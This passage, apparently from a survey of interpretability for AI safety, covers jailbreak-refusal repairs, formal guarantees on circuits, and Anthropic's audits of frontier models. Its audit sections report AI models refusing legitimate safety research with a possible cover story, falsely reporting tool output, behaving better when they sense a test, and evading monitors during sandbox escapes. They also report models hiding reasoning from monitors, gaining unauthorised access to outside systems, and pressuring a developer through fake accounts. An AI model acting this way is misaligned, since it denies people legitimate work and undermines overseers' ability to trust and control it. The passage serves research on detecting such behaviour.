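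Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask, found a faithful circuit with fewer than a tenth of the model's 1.6 million edges, but edge attribution patching didn't. The researchers then set a circuit of 5% of the edges to zero and used this altered model to generate the first token of the reply and the original model to generate the rest. As a baseline, they used a random first token.

| How the first token was chosen | Refusals, hacking and theft | Refusals, general harmful requests |
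|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Circuit for one answer token ablated | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Circuit for three answer tokens ablated | 0.48 | 0.80 |

On the general prompts, ablation led to 40 refusals out of 50, compared with 15 for the random token. On hacking and theft, the gap was smaller, with 24 refusals compared with 14. The random baseline shows that much of the effect comes from disturbing the first word, after which the original model often refuses by itself. A stronger comparison would have been to ablate a random 5% of edges, or to begin every reply with "I cannot".

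The altered model was also badly damaged. Its full replies were nonsensical, and even at the start of a reply it often repeated tokens and almost always settled on the same output. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't test other abilities or measure how often the method would refuse harmless requests, so a model that began every reply with a refusal would do well on their test. The experiment shows that the circuit influences the opening of a jailbroken reply, but the repair has not yet passed basic checks for side effects.

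### Damage close to the repair

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) introduces a test for this kind of side effect. Its subtitle refers to activation patching, but all four repair methods it evaluates are forms of steering, which push activations towards refusal and don't replace or ablate the components of a circuit. The results therefore can't show whether repairs at located parts work, though the same test would suit those repairs.

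To build the benchmark from real failures, the researchers ran 15,314 harmful prompts through eight open models. They used a classifier and a ranking by another model to find the most serious answers, then checked the leading candidates by hand. They kept 50 failures for each model, 400 in total. For every failure, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours keep the structure of the original prompt but ask for something innocent, and the other five use its alarming words in a harmless context.

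After a good repair, the model refuses the original prompt and its harmful variants but still answers similar harmless prompts. Canesse and colleagues report the rates for harmful and harmless prompts separately. The classifier used to identify refusals agreed with human judges 92.6% of the time.

They applied the steering methods to four models. AST steers the model towards refusal on every prompt, and CAST does so only when the activations match a learned pattern. AdaSteer steers more or less strongly depending on how harmful the prompt appears, while AlphaSteer learns an adjustment designed to leave ordinary prompts unchanged. The table gives the results for two of the models, in percent.

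| Method | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: harmless answered | Llama 8B: MMLU | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless answered | Gemma 4B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
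| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |

CAST shows that a general score can miss damage to a model. In Llama, it lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of harmless, jailbreak-like questions that the model answered fell by 26.3 points. In Gemma, the falls were 0.52 and 22.0 points. MMLU tests academic subjects and contains few questions that resemble jailbreaks, so it can't detect that a model has begun refusing innocent questions, such as those about chemicals or computer security.

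A repair can also lower MMLU while the model still answers most harmless neighbours. With AdaSteer, the share Mistral 7B answered fell only from 99.2% to 96.0%, but its MMLU score fell by 11.9 points. AlphaSteer did much the same in Gemma. A repair therefore has to pass both tests, and few of these did. The best overall was probably AlphaSteer in Qwen 3B, where the model refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and answered 94.2% of the harmless ones, though its MMLU score fell by 4.9 points.

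Harmless prompts that share a jailbreak's alarming words, and those that share its structure, help to identify what went wrong with a repair. In Llama, AlphaSteer rarely refused harmless prompts because of alarming words, but it often refused those with the jailbreak's structure. In Gemma, CAST's larger losses were on the prompts with alarming words. A developer could use this difference to choose which harmless examples to add when adjusting the repair.

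The evidence for SafeSeek's claimed precision comes largely from general benchmarks of the kind that CAST passed. Yu and colleagues also compared replies to prompts without the trigger. For Llama's refusal backdoor, the repair lowered the replies' word-overlap score against the expected answers from 80.2 to 72.1 on the original dataset, but left it almost unchanged on a new one. They didn't test prompts that resemble the trigger without containing it, which would be the closest equivalent to PatchBench's harmless neighbours.

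## Deriving guarantees from circuits

PatchBench tests each repair on a few dozen prompts, and an attacker can always write others. If researchers understood the mechanism behind a behaviour, they might be able to bound what the model does on prompts nobody has tried.

Papers use the word "guarantee" for three different results. The first is a proof that bounds a model's performance over all possible inputs. The second is a proof that covers every small change to particular inputs, or to the activations patched into the network. The third is a statistical confidence bound on an average over a stated distribution, which has a known chance of being wrong.

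### Proofs over every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models get 99.92% of all possible inputs right. The researchers wanted to use the weights to prove a lower bound on this accuracy.

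Each proof has two parts. A general argument shows that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. Running the calculation on one model's weights then gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic in the calculation.

The simplest method is to run the model on all $64^4$ (16.8 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy, but each number added to the input multiplies the number of sequences by 64. The researchers could do this only for inputs of up to four numbers.

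Shorter proofs use knowledge of the mechanism. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as 45. Because attention takes a weighted average, the researchers could show that complicated sequences are no harder for the model than certain simple ones. To prove that the model is right on (7, 50, 31, 12), they only need to check sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as (7, 50, 7, 12) and (31, 50, 31, 12).

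| Calculation | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the attention mechanism to avoid checking every set of three | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third needs a sixteenth of the second's arithmetic but loses another 25 points.

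A proof has to assign the worst possible values to the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out, which weakens the bound. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. The bound from a compact proof, however, remains true even when understanding is incomplete.

The averaging step shows how understanding can tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a score is $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, and a short proof can vary only two of the variables at a time. Let $f$ be 0 when $y=1$ and 10 when $y=2$, while $g$ is about 10 when $y=1$ and about 0 when $y=2$, give or take 1 depending on $z$. The total is never below 9. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, because their minima occur at different values of $y$. A researcher who knows that $g$ depends mostly on $y$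 can first add its average for each $y$ to $f$. The minimum is then 10, and subtracting the remaining variation of 1 gives the correct bound of 9.

More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. Some of the proofs approximate the head's attention scores by a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be higher for models that fitted this pattern more closely.

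### How small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating the product by one pattern causes little error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof established almost nothing about accuracy.

This problem would be worse in deeper models. If each of ten layers could at worst double the error it receives, a proof would have to allow for an error about 1,000 times the original, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst, but the result would no longer be a proof.

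A bound of 95.3% on average accuracy also allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, although the average model makes only about 13,000. Neither number would be reassuring if a single error could be catastrophic. The method can bound measures other than accuracy, but only if someone can define them formally.

The bounds may be useful even when too loose to guarantee safety. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. The researcher turns the explanation into a program that takes the model's weights and returns a worst-case bound. A tight bound indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a short calculation indicates that it is simple.

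### Proofs over a neighbourhood

A circuit can match the full model on every image in a test set but stop matching when one of those images changes slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably keep matching. They use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region breaks a stated rule. The verifier either finds a proof, finds an input that breaks the rule, or runs out of time.

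They join the full model $G$ and a copy of the circuit $C$ into one network with a shared input, and ask the verifier to prove that

$$\lvert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rvert\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of a chosen image}$$

where $f$ is the logit of the correct class. The search resembles ACDC, except that it removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still passes.

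The experiments used four small image models and compared this method with the same search run on only the chosen images, usually three per circuit.

| Task | Components in the model | Ordinary circuits that pass the verifier | Size, ordinary | Size, proved | Time for the proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
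| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second. The proved circuits all pass by construction and are only slightly larger, but the guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods around the inputs. In the digit model, each input value can change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it barely simplified the model.

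The verifier can also certify circuits against changes in the activations that replace the rest of the model. It considers every set of activations that inputs in a chosen region can produce, instead of using zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test. For the object model, the proved circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they again simplified the model only slightly.

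These proofs establish only that a circuit agrees with the model near certain inputs. Showing that the model behaves well there would take a further proof about the circuit. The main tests compare only the correct class's logit and allow a gap of up to 2 for digits and 5 for traffic signs, so a certified circuit could still choose a different class from the model.

A guarantee can also cover the size of the circuit. Suppose a network outputs the XOR of its parts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One part carries the right answer, and two others carry identical copies of something irrelevant, which cancel out. Removing either copy alone breaks the output, so a search that tests one part at a time keeps all three, although the first part is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if adding components never breaks a circuit that works. They show that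 this condition holds when the circuit passes both kinds of test and the patching region contains the input region. They also have to assume that any mixture of activations from different inputs in that region can itself occur, which is demanding because later activations depend on earlier ones.

### What complexity theory rules out

Better software could speed up these searches, but some versions of the problem are hard for any algorithm. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed circuits made of individual neurons in MLPs. Finding a circuit below a given size that matches the network on a single input is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Requiring a match on all possible inputs puts the problem in a class that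 computer scientists believe is even harder.

The problem is still hard for shallow networks, under another standard assumption. No efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, either.

An easier goal is a quasi-minimal circuit, which matches the network and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, though the others may be unnecessary. An algorithm can find such a circuit efficiently for a given input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to this problem. They also think this helps explain why its circuits can contain superfluous parts and fail on new inputs.

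These are worst-case results, so they rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit. They don't rule out success on particular trained networks, whose structure may be easier to search, although Adolfi and colleagues doubt that the evidence so far supports this. They also don't show that a particular circuit found by ACDC is wrong. Because transformers contain MLPs, the results also apply to searches for individual neurons in language models.

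Some safety questions become manageable when they are narrow enough. Checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any group of neurons from a set is hard in general, but the computation needed depends mainly on the size of the set. Ten suspected backup neurons and one input give only 1,024 combinations to test.

### Confidence bounds that allow repeated checks

Sampling avoids the need to consider every input. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes a way to put reliable error bars on patching experiments, whose results vary with the prompts sampled. The researcher first specifies a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. Each trial draws an input and an intervention, runs the model and records a score between 0 and 1. The score could be whether a network and an algorithm agree after a swap, which averages to the IIA, or the share of the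 logit difference that a patch recovers.

With a sample size fixed in advance, a standard formula gives the margin of error. After 2,000 trials it is 0.030 at 95% confidence. But researchers often check the results as they arrive and stop when these look good, which gives chance more opportunities to mislead them. Asiaee therefore uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every sample size at once. A simple version is

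$$\hat\theta_n\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the average after $n$ trials and $\delta$ is the total permitted chance of error, here 0.05. The formula divides this allowance among all possible looks at the data. The first look uses 3 percentage points of the 5, the second 0.8, and so on, and the total never exceeds 5. After 2,000 trials, the margin is 0.070.

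In GPT-2 Small, restoring 13 heads from the IOI circuit recovered 0.972 of the clean behaviour on average. Subtracting 0.070 gives a lower bound of 0.902, so the researcher could claim a recovery of at least 0.90 but not 0.95.

Asiaee gets much tighter bounds with a method based on betting. It tests whether the true average could be as low as 0.90 by starting with an imaginary dollar and betting before each trial that the score will be higher. If the average is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence against 0.90, whenever it happens. If every score were 0.97 and the bet size were 0.5, each trial would multiply the money by 1 + 0.5 × (0.97 − 0.90) = 1.035, and the total would pass 20 dollars after 88 trials. In the actual experiment, certifying a recovery of 0.90 for the 13 heads took 102 trials, and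 certifying 0.95 took 357.

A precise average can still misrepresent the mechanism. Restoring only the three name movers certified a recovery of 0.90 after 110 trials, but their restored outputs already include the effects of earlier heads. Asiaee also clips recovery at 1, which hides any overshoot.

The result also depends on the stated interventions. Asiaee compared a digit-recognition network with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced with its value from another image, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%.

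A researcher can test suspected failures more often and reweight the scores so that they still estimate the original average. In Asiaee's direct comparison, a sampler that did this by learning from earlier failures took a median of 118 trials to show that agreement was below 70%, while ordinary random sampling took 88.

### The distance to a frontier model

Compact proofs are furthest from use on a frontier language model. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied have one layer, a vocabulary of 64 numbers, and none of the MLPs or layer normalisation found in ordinary language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow $10^{20}$ possible four-token prompts, which is too many to check individually. A shorter proof would need an explanation of the relevant computation across many layers, a way to stop errors from compounding, and a formal definition of the behaviour. That definition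 would be harder to write for "does not deceive the user" than for "the largest of four numbers".

Proofs over neighbourhoods exist for image models with up to 72 filters. Hadad and colleagues tested no transformers, but they expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve. Language models pose another problem. A small change to an image is easy to define as a range of pixel values, but rewording a prompt replaces whole tokens, so a proof about small changes to token embeddings might not cover any other prompt a user could write.

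Confidence bounds are the closest to practical use. Asiaee tested them on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, but the formulas don't depend on the model's size. A developer who can patch a frontier model could apply them now with a few hundred or a few thousand runs. The bounds would still cover only an average over the chosen prompts and interventions. If a dangerous failure occurs on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 2,000 prompts has about a 0.2% chance of including one that triggers it.

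## Audits of frontier models and the dispute over what they can show

Developers have to decide whether to release a frontier model even though nobody can yet prove how often it will deceive its users. To inform that decision, they audit the model by testing its behaviour, reviewing its training data and, increasingly, examining its activations. Much of the public evidence about this last method comes from Anthropic, which builds the models and chooses what to publish about them.

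### A planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. They trained the model to exploit the supposed errors of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. It learned, for example, that reward models supposedly give recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate, and it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

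The successful teams searched the training data, probed the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into features that are each active on few inputs. Their success didn't depend on tracing a circuit. Because all three teams also had the training data, their success doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped. Some of that data described the supposed errors openly, which made searching it unusually productive.

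Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a set of circuit studies the same year in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used attribution graphs, which trace the influence of features on a single output, mainly to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, a user asked for a difficult calculation and suggested an answer. The model's written working looked ordinary, but the graph indicated that the model had started from the suggested answer and chosen an intermediate result that would lead to it.

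Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model with the same kind of hidden objective as the one in the audit. They found features representing the supposed errors of reward models, and these features influenced the model's replies, but the researchers already knew what to look for. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku was already available, so these studies could not have affected its release.

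### What the 2026 system cards report

By early 2026 Anthropic was using several of these methods before releasing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the new model's tests, also reports results from activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues had studied earlier. Anthropic made an oracle by fine-tuning an early version of the model to take activations as input and describe their content in ordinary language.

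| What Anthropic investigated | Methods used on the internals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A false report of what a tool had returned | Attribution graph, sparse features, activation oracle | The model had used an answer it worked out earlier |
| Replies in the wrong language | Activation oracle, a sparse feature | The model represented a guess at the user's native language well before replying |
| Refusals to help with safety research | Sparse features, activation oracle | The model represented legitimate requests as harmful |
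| Behaviour when the model is less aware of being tested | Steering, activation oracle | Moderately more misbehaviour in some tests |
| Deliberate underperformance on biology questions | Steering | No significant change in scores |
| Changes during training | Sparse features at several checkpoints | No pattern that particularly concerned Anthropic |

Only the first of these investigations used a circuit method. A tool had returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but Opus 4.6 stated that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model meant to deceive the user. The attribution graph suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that attention to this earlier result outweighed attention to the tool's output when the model wrote its reply.

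The deception features became active on the words after the false report, where the activation oracle also described the reply as deceptive. Anthropic concludes that the model did not insert the number in order to deceive, but then represented its report as misleading. The graph distinguished what produced the answer from what the model represented afterwards, which the features alone could not do.

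However, Anthropic reports no experiment that suppressed the earlier result to see whether the model would then output 492. A standard attribution graph, which holds attention patterns fixed, also can't show why the model gave its own result instead of the tool's.

Steering provided more of the evidence on evaluation awareness. The researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation, and subtracted one set from the other. They then suppressed the resulting direction during automated behavioural audits of Opus 4.6. The model less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more, mainly by cooperating with harmful instructions. Three other directions for evaluation awareness, and some random ones, had much smaller effects.

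Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it may recognise attempts at misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested.

Anthropic states that none of the misaligned behaviour it found in Opus 4.6 affected its deployment assessment. The most practical result may have come from simple monitoring during training. In about one in a thousand reinforcement learning transcripts, features for evaluation awareness were active because the model suspected a test. The researchers used these transcripts to find the training environments that caused the suspicion.

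Accounts of later models mostly describe similar methods. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used gradients to find the sparse features that causally affect behaviour. This resembles attribution patching, but it identifies influential features without tracing the connections between them. All Things How reports that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic released the model without fully resolving this finding.

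Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, describes automated monitoring of activations. Anthropic says its analyses indicate that when Mythos 5 takes reckless actions, it is aware that some of them are transgressive. Anthropic also used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being graded, which changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The company still judged the risk from misalignment to be very low.

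Anthropic raised that rating to low in a risk report that August. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, repeats the new rating and attributes it to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In this case, evidence about what models had done changed a rating that earlier studies of their internals had left in place.

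### Why written reasoning is becoming less reliable

Developers also monitor models in use, often by having a second model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. This can catch a plan to misbehave only if the plan appears in the text. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned of this in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), after 25 interviews with experts. The technical report behind the December findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

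The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports some of the institute's figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

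Monitoring actions alone also became less effective. In the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version, which had its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

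Anthropic had seen a related change in Opus 4.6. In one test, the model was told to complete a harmful side task without attracting suspicion. It mentioned the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor. These results increase the demand for ways to read activations directly, but the institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Transcripts also leave open why a model behaved as it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a safety test in which the model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both predict the same behaviour in the test. Intervening on the models' representation of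 being tested could in principle distinguish the two explanations, if it removed the awareness and changed little else.

### An outside review of the case for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is unlikely. A central claim is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and the alignment assessment. In recent system cards, the work on model internals appears in the alignment assessment.

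Anthropic says each of the four lines of evidence supports, by itself, at most the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Combining evidence helps most when the different lines can't all fail for the same reason. But if earlier and current models both recognised their tests, good behaviour in those tests would be misleading about both. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

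METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

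Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers judged the whole safety argument, so their verdict doesn't measure how well interpretability works, but it does mean that Anthropic's studies of its models' internals had not closed the gap in that argument. If the models' limited capabilities are the main reason for reassurance, that reassurance will weaken as models improve.

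Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing benchmarks. An auditor who checks that a company followed its own procedure therefore can't tell whether the procedure would have caught a dangerous model.

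### Whether to invest in understanding models from the bottom up

In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for urgent investment in interpretability research. He thought extremely capable AI systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that deploying them without understanding how they work would be unacceptable. Behavioural tests could miss a deceptive model's aims, but examining its internals might reveal them, much as a brain scan can reveal a disease. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027, and urged other companies to invest more. He also supported export controls on advanced chips, partly because they could give interpretability research more time.

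Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, doubts that this approach can work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that a decade of effort had produced few useful results. More fundamentally, they argued that large models are complex systems, like weather or minds, and that an explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out most of what they do. Meteorologists forecast storms without tracking individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended a similar top-down approach to models, starting with directions in the activations that represent whole concepts such as honesty and studying how these affect behaviour.

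This objection is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model, because an explanation of one behaviour can be much smaller. For example, two competing sources for a number were enough to make sense of Opus 4.6's false report. But graphs give satisfying insight for only a quarter of prompts, so an auditor can't count on finding a short explanation for the behaviour that matters most. Evidence since 2025 also partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendation, since the steering experiments in the system cards use directions for whole concepts.

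Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, took a position between these in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that current methods make too many errors and leave too much unexplained to establish that a model is not deceptive. He added that better tools might not change this, because it is very hard to know whether a search has missed anything. He thought behavioural tests were also unreliable, since a capable model could recognise them and change its behaviour. He therefore recommended interpretability as one layer of defence alongside other imperfect methods.

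How much another layer helps depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the others. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of deceptive models get past both. If every deceptive model that passes the behavioural test also gets past the probe, the two together still miss 20%. Nanda's argument for layers therefore also supports using methods that don't rely on the model's cooperation or its written reasoning.

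His team had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority after comparing methods on a practical task. In March 2025 it reported that probes built on sparse autoencoders were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, especially prompts unlike the training data. In December it announced a broader shift away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest method first, so a circuit method would have to do something that a probe or a well-chosen prompt can't.

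Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they give a qualified answer. They see uses in editing knowledge, steering and monitoring, but write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches suit the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many. They list four kinds of risk: false confidence from partial or wrong explanations, failure after deployment, misuse, and the diversion of resources from other safety work. The last is a serious objection to Amodei's position, because interpretability can be valuable without being the best use of a limited safety budget.

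### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism. Their method finds such a mechanism 30% of the time when there is one, and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when there isn't. (All of these numbers are invented.) If $p$ is the initial probability, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{found})=\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)},\qquad P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{not found})=\frac{(1-d)p}{(1-d)p+(1-f)(1-p)}$$

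Finding a harmful mechanism raises the probability that the model has one from 10% to 77%, whereas finding nothing lowers it only to 7.3%. For finding nothing to lower it to 1%, the method would have to detect about 91% of harmful mechanisms, and nobody knows the real detection rate for frontier models.

A positive finding is strong evidence only if false alarms are rare. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the same finding would raise the probability to just 25%. The active deception features in Opus 4.6 could have led to a false alarm if Anthropic had treated them as proof of intent. Causal methods make a positive finding more convincing when an intervention changes the behaviour as predicted and control interventions don't. Even then, the finding establishes that the mechanism contributes to the behaviour, not that the model has a general plan to cause harm.

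There are several reasons to expect a low detection rate. Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it might miss anything the model represents only in other layers. Attribution graphs cover more layers, but they contain error terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Auditors also have to choose which transcripts to examine, because each attribution graph explains one output and a widely used model produces too many outputs to trace them all.

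A search can miss something even when nobody is hiding it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth. That incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, six months after publishing the model's system card. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases of similar or worse severity. These scans searched text for unauthorised access, which is much easier to define than a deceptive mechanism in a network's activations.

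A clean result can also create false confidence when auditors don't know what a positive result would look like. When Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests more realistic, it claimed that the work would undermine the tests. Anthropic suspected this was a cover story, but found no features suggesting concealment beyond those already active on the request itself. This is some evidence against a cover story, but it would be strong evidence only if the known features reliably activate when this model invents an excuse.

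The steering experiments have a similar weakness. Opus 4.6 still almost never resorted to blackmail in a test designed to tempt it when it was steered to suppress evaluation awareness. But the activation oracle found signs of awareness in many of these runs, even when the model didn't mention being tested. That count may be too high, because Anthropic counted a run as aware if any one of 50 sampled tokens produced a description that mentioned evaluation. Either way, the experiment doesn't show what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test.

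Auditors can sometimes answer a question with less work than tracing a mechanism would take. To check whether Opus 4.6 hid information in the wording of its reasoning, Anthropic retrained the base model on 11,000 mathematical transcripts, once with the original reasoning and once with paraphrases. The two versions performed about equally well, so any hidden code that the paraphrasing destroyed contributed little to performance on this kind of task. The test can't detect reasoning that the model never writes down, which is the problem the UK institute measured in GPT-6 Astra.

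Researchers need more exercises like the one with the planted objective to learn how far a clean audit can be trusted. Because the organisers know what they hid, they can count how often auditors miss it and compare circuit methods with probes and behavioural tests, with the same access and time for each. They should also include models with nothing hidden, to measure false alarms. The results might still overstate how well real audits work, because an objective planted through a few rounds of training could be easier to find than one that develops unnoticed.
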